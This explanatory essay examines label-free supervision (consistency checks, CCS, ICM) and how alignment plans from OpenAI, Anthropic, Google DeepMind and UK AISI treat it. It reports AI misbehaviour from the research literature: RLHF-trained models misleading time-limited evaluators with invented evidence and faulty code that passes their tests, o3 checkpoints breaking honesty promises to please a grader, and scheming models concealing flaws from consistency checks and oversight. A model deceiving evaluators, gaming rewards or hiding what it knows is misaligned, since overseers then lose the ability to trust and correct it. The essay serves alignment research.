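# The role of label-free supervision in plans for overseeing superhuman AI

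## Why human labels run out and what could replace them

Label-free supervision trains or tests an AI model without correct answers supplied from outside. It relies instead on how well models' answers fit together, or on knowledge the models already hold. Developers usually train a language model to predict very large amounts of text (pretraining), then shape its behavior with labels, which are outside verdicts on examples, such as "correct", "incorrect" or "better than the other answer". Many labels come from people. Label-free methods matter to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because people will not be able to reliably judge much of what superhuman systems produce.

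### Training on human judgment

The best-known way to train on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call RLHF very effective when evaluators can tell good behavior from bad.

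*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts that approval. Training directly optimizes only the predicted approval. On easy tasks the three almost always agree, so the difference hardly matters.

In a harder case, a developer asks a model to read a study and judge whether its result is sound. The study reports that a new training method removes deceptive behavior from language models, and that the effect will survive in the next, more capable generation. Specialists who have read the study disagree, and none of them can settle the matter. The model has been trained on thousands of similar experiments and may well have information that points to a flaw they all missed, but nobody can mark its answer right or wrong.

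*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls this sort of work a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for a good output, and it is hard to supervise when human judgment of it is systematically flawed. Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, because experts can verify success. Much of alignment research is fuzzy because researchers cannot let a possibly dangerous system have the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. They study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests, and judge what the substitutes imply. Physicists also make errors of judgment, but they tend to discover them. For example, they gave up the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, after Michelson and Morley's experiments and special relativity. A wrong safety verdict, however, could lead a developer to deploy the system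 before anyone finds the error.

At the start of 2026, specialists could still judge most alignment work. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team and later moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that January that alignment was still "on easy mode", because researchers could read and understand what models produced. Evidence from peer review fits his description. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. All three AI reviewers beat the lowest-rated human on every dimension, and they raised a distinct 26% of issues that no human had. But the comparison could not have been scored without scientists who could tell which criticisms were correct.

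### When the model knows more than the judge

Suppose the developer uses the specialists' majority verdict as the label anyway. Random errors do fairly little harm because they tend to cancel out over many examples. Habits the specialists share do more harm. If they usually trust studies with large samples and tidy graphs, a model can match their labels best by learning to favor such studies too.

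Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analyzed this failure in the abstract. Latent knowledge is information a model holds internally, whether or not its outputs report it. They imagine adding a component that answers questions about what the model has worked out, and describe two ways it could operate. A "direct translator" puts the model's own picture of the situation into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the visible evidence. Both give the same answers to questions that people always get right, so training on those questions cannot favor one over the other. When the labels contain human mistakes, training favors the simulator because it reproduces them. A simulator asked about the deception study would answer "sound" whenever the specialists would.

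Burns and colleagues saw a milder form of copying when they trained strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker ones. In many cases, the strong models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, a somewhat reassuring trend that the experiment wasn't designed to produce.

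Reinforcement learning can fail in another way. It trains the model to give answers that win approval, and an answer can win approval by being correct or by being hard to fault. In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured this effect on two tasks with known answers, programming and questions about long passages. Evaluators had three minutes per question and ten per program. After RLHF, the share of programs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On the reading task, under one of the two reward models, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. These were small models even for 2024, and the time limits probably account for part of the effect. However, more time may not give the specialists with the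 deception study what they lack.

More recent models can reason about the grader itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and used synthetic documents to give copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. Late in the run, the model broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. OpenAI did not release these models, but the results suggest that a strong optimizer trained with a flawed grader aims for whatever the grader will accept. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that, in research, the errors that survive such training cluster among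 those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Three responses

One response is to strengthen the judge. Scalable oversight covers methods that do this, often with AI help, so that the overseer can judge a system more capable than itself. The specialists might have a second model criticize the study, or have two models argue opposite sides. They might also split the question into parts small enough to check: did both groups of models see the same prompts, and does the statistic follow from the data? (The term has a wider use as well. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* applies it to the whole problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers.)

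These methods also have gaps. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that debate assumes one debater will argue for the correct answer, but oversight matters most when nobody knows whether to trust any of the models. Splitting a question into parts helps less when the parts share a hidden assumption, because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

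Another response is to accept the judge's limits and rely on generalization, which is how a model extends its training to cases not covered in it. Weak-to-strong generalization means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels in the hope that it outperforms the supervisor. The developer would train on the specialists' verdicts, errors included, and hope that the model learns what they were trying to judge. Easy-to-hard generalization means training a model on easy tasks with reliable labels in the hope that it performs well on hard ones. For the deception study, the easy tasks might be old studies that later work has clearly confirmed or refuted. Either plan could produce a human simulator instead, since it fits both the flawed labels and the easy ones. A researcher posting as Ansh on the forum LessWrong treats stronger oversight and better generalization as independent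 approaches to one problem and recommends combining them freely.

Another option is unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to report or use what it already knows without training it on external labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) reason that pretraining has already given models rich representations of concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, so later training should not need to teach them much. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. An earlier method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a sign of truth in the model's internal activations. Anthropic also suggests that honest answers may share an identifiable structure, which would let an overseer recognize them without knowing the truth.

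For the deception study, the developer could ask for the probability that the result is sound and, separately, the probability that it is not. Or the developer could ask which of two studies is sounder, then ask again with the order swapped. In either case, the developer can notice inconsistent answers without knowing the right one.

### Training on consistency and testing for it

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers fit together. Suppose the model gives the study a probability of 0.8 of being sound and, in a separate conversation, a probability of 0.5 of being unsound. The two numbers should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.3. If the right probability of soundness is p, the combined error is |0.8 − p| + |0.5 − (1 − p)|, which is at least 0.3 for any p. The developer therefore knows, without any labels, that at least one answer is wrong. But answers of 0.9 and 0.1 would pass the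 check even if the study were worthless, and a human simulator that shared the specialists' mistakes could produce them.

Much depends on how the developer uses the 1.3. In testing, it is only a measurement, and the developer responds by flagging the verdict, passing it to people, or relying on the model less. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes one such signal, which uses disagreement between models to detect likely errors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a same-sized model from a different family worked as well as a substantially stronger one. On open-ended trivia questions, the stronger model worked better.

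The developer trains the model to bring the sum closer to 1. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a method with a stage of this type. That stage uses no labels and trains a model toward confident preferences that stay the same when the two answers swap places. Other parts of the method do use a weak model's labels.

Whether developers use consistency as a test or a training target affects how much evidence a pass provides. If nobody trained a model for consistency and its verdicts still agree across many rewordings, that is some evidence of a stable view behind them. If the model was trained for consistency, agreement is expected. The training might have drawn out real knowledge, or it might have removed contradictions that would have exposed a mistake. Similarly, in the 2024 RLHF experiments, human approval became a worse guide to correctness once training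 optimized for it. The two uses can overlap in practice, because a developer who keeps producing new versions until one passes the check is selecting for consistency, even if no training step targets it. Still, a person can coherently support label-free tests and distrust label-free training, and the dispute over these methods is mostly about training.

### Small models as stand-ins

Comparing the responses requires a score, and a score requires correct answers, which the deception study does not have. Burns and colleagues therefore built an analogy. A small model plays the human, and a larger model plays the superhuman system, on tasks where the researchers do have the true labels. They train the small model and record its performance. They train the large model on the small model's labels. Then they train the large model separately on the true labels, which gives a ceiling. Performance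 gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that a method closes:

PGR = (trained student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If a weak supervisor has 60% accuracy, the student trained on its labels has 75% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A student with 60% accuracy would have a PGR of 0. A student that reached 80% would have a PGR of 1 but still get a fifth of the answers wrong, so a method with a high PGR brings out most of what the model can do, but the model may still not be good enough to trust. The formula also works when the student learns without the supervisor's labels, and Leike lists unsupervised elicitation among the areas where PGR can measure progress.

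Using small models is also fast and cheap, and it doesn't require recruiting people. Wen and colleagues chose a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a student with four billion. The teacher did better than chance, the student had clear room to improve on it, and each training run took less than two hours.

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which the analogy may make the methods look better than they are. First, superhuman models will probably represent human behavior in detail, so they may easily copy human errors, whereas training has given today's large models little incentive to learn the quirks of small ones. Second, today's models were pretrained on text by people who could do the test tasks, so they have already seen examples of human-level performance. Knowledge that no person has may be less salient in a model and harder to elicit.

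### The question in dispute

Some developers hope to hand over work such as judging the deception study to an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research at or above the level of human researchers. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building a "roughly human-level" one, then using vast computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence step by step. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the name for Claude agents working on one well-defined problem, and warns that later systems could produce an "alien science" that people struggle to verify.

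Scheming means deliberately behaving well during training or testing in order to pursue other goals later, though definitions vary. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), uses the term for models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power, while Bowkis and colleagues use it for any covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. Under either definition, good behavior is ambiguous evidence, because training against scheming may remove it or, as OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns, only teach the model to hide it better.

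A scheming model could recognize the flaw in the deception study but call the study sound however the question is worded, so a consistency check would find no contradiction. A model that is not scheming might have the same knowledge and need only the right training to report it. How much a plan can rely on label-free signals depends partly on which kind of model the developer has, and the developer may not know. One view is that these signals should be the main training method wherever human verdicts fail. Another is that developers should keep weak or easy labels to establish which question the model is answering, and add label-free signals to improve on those labels. The most cautious view is that consistency should not be used in training at all, only to catch answers that cannot all be right.

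## What published alignment plans say about label-free supervision

The main alignment plans and research agendas that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute published from 2023 to 2025 either omit label-free supervision or list it only as a possible addition to another method or a topic for research. An omission is weak evidence that a method fails, since the planners may have expected someone else to study it. These organizations usually hoped that scalable oversight would provide a training signal where human judgment was no longer enough.

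### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and have it do much of the work.

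Soon afterwards, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan asked what "human-level" meant in practice. Leike expected AI to take over the team's work one type of task at a time. Some of these tasks are ordinary engineering, such as running an experiment. Others require judging which experiments are worth running, and Leike thought the team should concentrate on automating those, because the wider field would automate the engineering anyway. These judgment tasks are largely fuzzy, like judging the deception study, and they limit how much automation can increase output. Leike hoped to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the work, but if people still did a tenth of it, total output could rise only about tenfold.

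The plan had three parts:

- **Training.** Scalable oversight would supply a signal on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. The team would also study how models generalize from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
- **Validation.** Automated searches would look for problematic behavior, and for problems inside the model.
- **Stress testing.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst of them.

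The announcement does not name any label-free method. The work on generalization comes closest. Leike told Filan that Collin Burns, first author of the paper that introduced CCS, was leading this work, and described its aim in terms close to unsupervised elicitation. Leike said that RLHF reinforces what people believe, while generalization might bring out the model's "true best beliefs", though the team had not yet shown that it could. The method was a form of easy-to-hard generalization, so it still started from labels.

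Leike had originally wanted to avoid relying on this kind of generalization by making sure that the tasks people checked were similar to the ones they didn't. The new idea was to train one model through generalization and validate it with scalable oversight and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and to train another through scalable oversight and validate it with generalization. The two models could then check each other's answers without labels.

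### Appendix G of the weak-to-strong paper

The team's first paper on generalization came out in December 2023, along with a $10 million grants program that Burns and colleagues announced for outside research on aligning superhuman AI. Appendix G of the paper explains how weak-to-strong generalization fits into the July plan, which Burns and colleagues restate in four steps:

1. Obtain a model capable enough to automate alignment research.
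2. Align it with the most scalable techniques available.
3. Validate it with the best evaluation tools available.
4. Have it do the research needed to align much smarter systems.

Weak-to-strong generalization belongs to the second step. The first model that can do this research will probably already be superhuman in important ways, so Burns and colleagues doubt that RLHF will be enough to align it. They would use weak supervision to get specific judgments from it: whether a statement is true, whether an action endangers people, whether a system has followed its instructions, and whether code contains a backdoor. Ideally, these judgments would be robust enough to serve as a reward model. If not, people might still question the model by hand and use its answers to develop something better.

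The appendix mentions consistency only in a footnote, as a check on what weak supervision has already produced. According to the footnote, developers would ideally elicit several related concepts and check that the answers agree. For instance, a model should not judge a program safe to run and also report that it contains a dangerous backdoor.

The main text comes closer to giving label-free supervision a role in training. In a list of future work, Burns and colleagues name three properties that the desired generalization should have, and researchers may be able to measure all three without correct answers. The model should disagree with its weak supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. The concept it learns should be natural to it, so that eliciting the concept takes little change to the model. Its answers should also be consistent, under tests ranging from basic logic to cross-examination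 over many prompts. A model can generalize in many ways from the same flawed labels, and properties like these could help rule some of them out. Researchers would still use the labels to specify the task.

One assumption behind the plan, also listed in Appendix G, is that a model fresh from pretraining will be highly intelligent but will have no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive its trainers. Another is that it will have a concept such as honesty that is natural enough to elicit and that extends to new cases in a way people would endorse. Burns and colleagues do not take either assumption for granted. Purely label-free training seems to need both too, because it depends on a model that already has the right concept and isn't hiding it. Replacing weak labels with consistency would therefore leave two of the plan's larger risks in place.

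### Leike's combinations and compute target

Six days after the paper's release, Leike (2023), in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, described eight ways to use the two approaches together:

- People compare responses with AI assistance, and a strong reward model generalizes from their choices.
- People judge debates between models, and a strong model generalizes their judgments to new debates.
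- Models split a task into smaller and smaller parts, and a reward model trained by weak-to-strong generalization supervises the smallest ones.
- Developers apply weak-to-strong generalization to the assistant itself, then use that assistant in a scalable oversight procedure.
- Developers do the same in reverse order.
- Developers use scalable oversight wherever it works and rely on generalization elsewhere, for example where judging an answer is no easier than producing it.
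- Developers train a model with scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a weak-to-strong reward model.
- Developers train a model with a weak-to-strong reward model, then have people use that model as an assistant while they look for problems in its behavior.

All eight start from some form of human supervision, and none trains a model on the consistency of its answers. Later in the essay, Leike lists label-free consistency checks that could make it harder for a model to lie.

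Leike also worried that using weak-to-strong generalization on tasks that nobody can evaluate requires a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably understand when its overseers were taking that leap, which would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. Leike therefore preferred to use generalization for validation, or to make scalable oversight work with less data. The worry applies at least as strongly to purely label-free training, which lacks even weak labels to compare the results with.

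Leike's rough target in the essay was for these methods to work on models up to about four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) beyond human level in effective pretraining compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Superintelligence might be more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level, and aligning it would be the automated researcher's job.

Leike thought existing ideas might cover the four:

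| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Simple weak-to-strong generalization | 1 |
| Judging work is easier than producing it | 1 to 2 |
| Scalable oversight and other techniques | the remaining 1 to 2 |

Some evidence supported the second line. In experiments with InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, the gap between the work people could produce and the work they could judge was equivalent to two or three orders of magnitude. Leike also gave a personal example. He probably would not have thought of weak-to-strong generalization, which was Burns's idea, but he could quickly see that it was worth pursuing.

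This budget does not list label-free signals separately, although they could count among the "other techniques". Leike called the target of four orders of magnitude a rough educated guess. It may be too low, because models' skills are uneven. A model that beats human researchers at every relevant task will probably be far better than them at many, and so might exceed human level by more than the target.

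### What became of the team

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. OpenAI said its other research efforts would absorb the team's work, Quartz reported. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power and that the company's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One said nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

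By August, Burns had also left OpenAI, as had two other contributors to the weak-to-strong paper, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu (Fortune, 2024). The plan therefore ended before anyone had tested most of it. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team's end is not evidence that those ideas, or the label-free signals that might have supported them, would have failed.

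### Anthropic's research directions

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published a few months before OpenAI set out its approach, describes four main hopes: scaling up supervision, interpretability, a better understanding of generalization, and process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for following steps that people understand instead of for its results. It does not mention consistency training or unsupervised elicitation. Anthropic wanted to turn a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of good AI supervision, which still requires people to provide the initial supervision.

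Anthropic included label-free methods in the research directions it recommended in 2025, but that document is not a plan. Anthropic calls it a "tasting menu" of open problems and says it is not a list of what the company is working on. An entry in it shows little more than that someone on Anthropic's alignment team thought the problem was important.

Self-consistency gets one sentence, under weak-to-strong generalization. Anthropic suggests that there might be unsupervised ways to improve such generalization, such as regularizing the student model to be self-consistent. To regularize a model is to add a penalty during training that discourages some kinds of solution. In a simple version, training would minimize

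total loss = label loss + λ × inconsistency

where the label loss measures disagreement with the weak labels, and λ sets how much a contradiction costs by comparison. With λ at zero, this is ordinary weak-to-strong training. Without the label loss, it is purely label-free. Anthropic's suggestion is somewhere between the two, with consistency as an addition to weak labels.

Anthropic discusses honesty under a separate heading, where it presents the search for a structure common to honest answers as an alternative to improving the overseer. Of the methods it cites there, CCS is label-free, but several others train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on statements that people have marked true or false. Anthropic particularly wants to know how such techniques perform on models that have learned to give untruthful answers.

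Another entry, on anomaly detection, is label-free in a looser sense. It proposes flagging inputs that cause unusual activity inside a model, which requires no prior examples of failure. Such activity may or may not accompany a false answer.

### Google DeepMind's preference for debate

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, the most detailed of these. It has two lines of defense against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals. They also treat the model as an untrusted insider, using monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the training fails. The plan covers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later.

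Shah and colleagues discuss label-free methods in part of one subsection, on ways to sidestep the problem of improving human oversight. They mention three: enforcing logical consistency in particular domains, looking for contradictory forecasts that a gambler could profit from whatever happened, and CCS. Their main objection is that these methods cannot guarantee that a consistent set of answers reflects what the model knows rather than the beliefs of a character it is simulating. They expect progress to come mostly from experiments unless there is a major theoretical advance.

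Shah and colleagues planned to focus most heavily on debate. Computer scientists can analyze debate mathematically, as a game with rules and winning strategies, so they can study some of its properties before superhuman systems exist. Shah and colleagues were more hopeful about improving oversight in this way than about learning to control generalization well enough to depend on it.

This preference rested more on theory than on results. Shah and colleagues report that, in one broad set of experiments, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak judge directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In another, training the debaters improved the judge's accuracy by only about 4%. Debate also depends on models putting their reasons into words. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely on statistical patterns or concepts that have no short description,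 and say that oversight should somehow take these into account. Label-free methods might help here, because a consistency check can compare verdicts without any explanation of them, though Shah and colleagues do not suggest this use.

### Two agendas from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body known as UK AISI, published two documents in 2025 that treat label-free supervision very differently.

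In May, UK AISI's alignment team released a research agenda. The team planned to start by trying to train honest AI systems through scalable oversight, using debate as its first example. It also planned to write safety case sketches, which outline the argument that a system is safe and mark the gaps for other researchers to fill. Each argument would include an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process will meet a given specification if it has enough data, computing power and other resources.

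The agenda's long list of open problems does not include label-free training. One of the problems is systematic human error, which leads some researchers to consider dropping human labels. The team responds by changing the rules of debate so that a dishonest debater cannot exploit the questions that people get wrong. This approach still relies on human answers and assumes that people are right about most questions.

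In August, UK AISI published research priorities for the Alignment Project, an international fund it supports. One agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, opens with a section called "Consistency Training (unsupervised Scalable Oversight)". No other agenda described here gives label-free supervision such prominence.

UK AISI notes that ICM nearly matched training on human labels, and asks whether it could extend to tasks that people cannot easily label. Its example is advice on designing experiments, where feedback arrives only after someone runs the experiment. UK AISI says that making models honest on such tasks would require unsupervised methods, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had made in their plans.

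It also warns that some of these methods could cause misalignment, and lists several open questions, including whether consistency training could correct a model that was misaligned to begin with, and what would lead training to an aligned set of answers if a misaligned set is also consistent. Scale is another problem. Some questions have an obvious partner. For example, "if A, then B" should get the same answer as "if not B, then not A". But a verdict on the deception study bears on countless other questions about models, training and statistics, and the model would have to discover which ones matter. Nobody knows whether consistency across any fixed number of questions is enough to make all of a model's answers consistent.

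These are questions for applicants, and the institute has not committed to the method. UK AISI says many of the project's alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate, and that it wants to develop other areas in similar detail. Elsewhere, it says it expects to use AI to assist people on tasks where human supervision is unavailable. According to UK AISI, the fund's first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, but that total covers every research area, so it does not show how much went to consistency training.

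### Statements from 2026

OpenAI's recent statements put more weight on containing and monitoring models. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. It also devoted a section to monitoring generalization, so that part of the 2023 agenda is still a concern. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. Its headings do not mention label-free supervision, although the alignment tests could include consistency checks. The comparison with 2023 is also imperfect because the newer document is about managing the risks of current models, whereas the Superalignment plan was a research program.

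Researchers at Anthropic have remained interested in label-free methods, as shown by Leike's January essay and the automated-researcher experiments that used a consistency stage. Other work there has kept to tasks with an external measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop fixes for problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They chose these problems partly because public benchmarks can score the results, and they count eliciting a model's latent knowledge among the tasks that remain hard to supervise.

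| Plan or statement | Date | Role of label-free supervision | Main reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Core views* | March 2023 | None named | Scaled supervision, interpretability, process-oriented learning |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2023 | None named | Scalable oversight and generalization |
| Burns and colleagues, main text and Appendix G | December 2023 | Desired property of generalization; check on elicited answers | Weak-to-strong generalization |
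| Leike, combinations | December 2023 | Checks for lying | Scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization |
| Anthropic, research directions | 2025 | Possible aid to weak-to-strong generalization; part of honesty research | None, as a list of open problems |
| Shah and colleagues | April 2025 | Part of one subsection | Debate, monitoring and access controls |
| UK AISI, alignment team | May 2025 | Absent from the list of problems | Debate, with theoretical guarantees |
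| UK AISI, Alignment Project | August 2025 | Research priority with its own heading | Many areas, with most detail on scalable oversight and debate |
| OpenAI, frontier risk | November 2026 | Not in the headings | Containment, alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards |

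## The case for label-free training as the main method

None of these plans relies mainly on label-free training. In December 2022, a year before the weak-to-strong paper, Collin Burns argued for giving it a central role. Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought that debate and similar ways of improving human supervision had a reasonable chance of working, but that too much of the field was pursuing them. Burns also thought a refined version of CCS could become a key part of an alignment scheme that still works on superhuman models.

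### No boundary at human level

Burns started from the problem that researchers want to know what will work on models that people cannot supervise, but can experiment only on existing models, which people can mostly supervise. Success with human labels on existing models is weak evidence about what will work on the others, because the labels get worse when people cannot supervise the model.

A label-free method works the same way whether or not people can check the answers. Suppose the developer has a thousand old studies that later work has clearly confirmed or refuted. The developer runs a label-free method on the studies and uses the outcomes only to score it. The developer can then run the method on the deception study in the same way, but with no outcome to score it against. A supervised method would have to switch from reliable labels to the specialists' disputed ones. Burns therefore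 argued that, all else being equal, a label-free method that works on questions people can check is more likely to work on those they can't.

By Burns's strict standard, a pretrained model's outputs are unsupervised only in a weak sense, because the model is predicting what people would write. CCS avoids the outputs and reads the model's activations instead. ICM would not meet this standard because it depends on the model's predictions.

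Burns pointed out a gap in this argument. The model may change past human level even if the method stays the same. Burns guessed that language models of the time represented only something like "what a human would say is true", whereas a superhuman model might also represent its own conclusions. The two can't be told apart on the thousand old studies, because informed people now know the answers, so both would give the same ones. Success on those studies supports the extrapolation only if the method would still find the right feature in a model that has both.

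### How CCS works

Burns had three reasons to think that a search without labels could find truth. First, networks learn features that help with their task, and tracking whether a passage is accurate helps a model predict text, because accurate passages tend to continue accurately. Second, networks often represent such features simply, sometimes as a single direction in their activations. Third, truth is logically consistent, so "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals" must have opposite truth values, while a feature such as "mentions an animal" has the same value for both.

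Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this reasoning into a procedure:

1. **Build contrast pairs.** Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". One of the two texts is true, but nobody marks which.
2. **Record the activations.** Run each text through the model and save its internal state at the last token (a word or part of a word), which is a long list of numbers.
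3. **Normalize.** Average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them. Do the same for the "No" texts.
4. **Fit a probe.** Find a direction in the normalized activations that converts each text into a probability of being true. The model itself does not change.
5. **Answer.** Average the probability for "Yes" with one minus the probability for "No".

Normalization is meant to prevent a trivial solution. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the final word. A probe that detected only this word could give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0. Its outputs would be perfectly consistent and confident, but it would answer "yes" to every question. Subtracting the averages is meant to remove the difference in the final word and leave the difference between true and false.

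The probe computes p = σ(θ · x + b), where x is the normalized activation, θ is the direction, b is an offset, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Writing p+ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p− for the "No" text, CCS chooses θ and b to minimize the average over all pairs of

loss = (p+ + p− − 1)² + min(p+, p−)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The confidence term, on the right, is zero when at least one of them is zero. If p+ is 0.8 and p− is 0.3, the sum is 1.1, so the consistency term is 0.1², or 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.3, so the confidence term is 0.3², or 0.09, and the two terms add up to a loss of 0.10. The probability of "yes" is the average of 0.8 and 1 − 0.3, or 0.75.

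Neither term is enough alone, as some other values show:

| p+ | p− | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With only the consistency term, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything. With only the confidence term, it could call every text false.

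The last two rows of the table have the same loss, although one probe classifies "cats are mammals" as true and the other classifies it as false. Reversing a consistent probe swaps "true" and "false" everywhere and leaves the loss unchanged. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is true. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of fourteen small language models, uses a different label-free method that has the same limit, because it identifies an axis only up to its sign.

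Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell without labels which group contains the true statements. If two statements are in opposite groups, one is true and one is false, so the combined statement "both are true" must be false. Whichever group contains the combined statement is the false one, provided that the model represents combined statements properly. In their evaluation, they instead scored each probe on the test questions twice, treating each group in turn as the true one, and kept the better result. A small amount of label information therefore entered the scores, and no probe could score below 50%.

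### What the 2022 experiments found

The experiments covered six language models, all small by today's standards, and ten datasets of questions on topics such as the sentiment of reviews and the endings of short stories. The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards particular answers. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, which Burns and colleagues treated as a ceiling. CCS closed about 24% of the gap between asking directly and using labels. Its accuracy also varied about half as much as that of direct questioning when the wording of the prompt changed.

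The more interesting test for alignment was whether CCS would keep working when a model's outputs were wrong. The team put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may not have been imitating falsehood, since a series of correct answers had a similar effect. CCS was also robust only when it read the part of the network that processes the question. When it read the part that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

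These results were good evidence that activations contain usable information about truth, but weaker evidence that CCS finds it because of logical consistency. Two simpler methods, which grouped the differences between paired activations without using the CCS loss, averaged 70.1% and 70.2%. Most of the accuracy may have come from the contrast pairs, and later experiments showed that CCS can find features unrelated to truth.

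### Three worries about more capable models

Burns did not expect CCS to work unchanged on "GPT-n", a hypothetical future language model far beyond human level, and had three worries about the method. The least serious was that it was unreliable, as prototypes usually are.

A more serious worry was that GPT-n's knowledge might not be connected to language. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, has superhuman concepts of board positions, but no sentence corresponds to them. GPT-n might similarly have everything needed to judge the deception study, yet never compute whether the sentence "this result is sound" is true.

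The remaining worry was that CCS would find a feature other than truth. If GPT-n still learns by predicting human text, it will presumably keep representing what a human would say, and that feature is about as consistent as truth.

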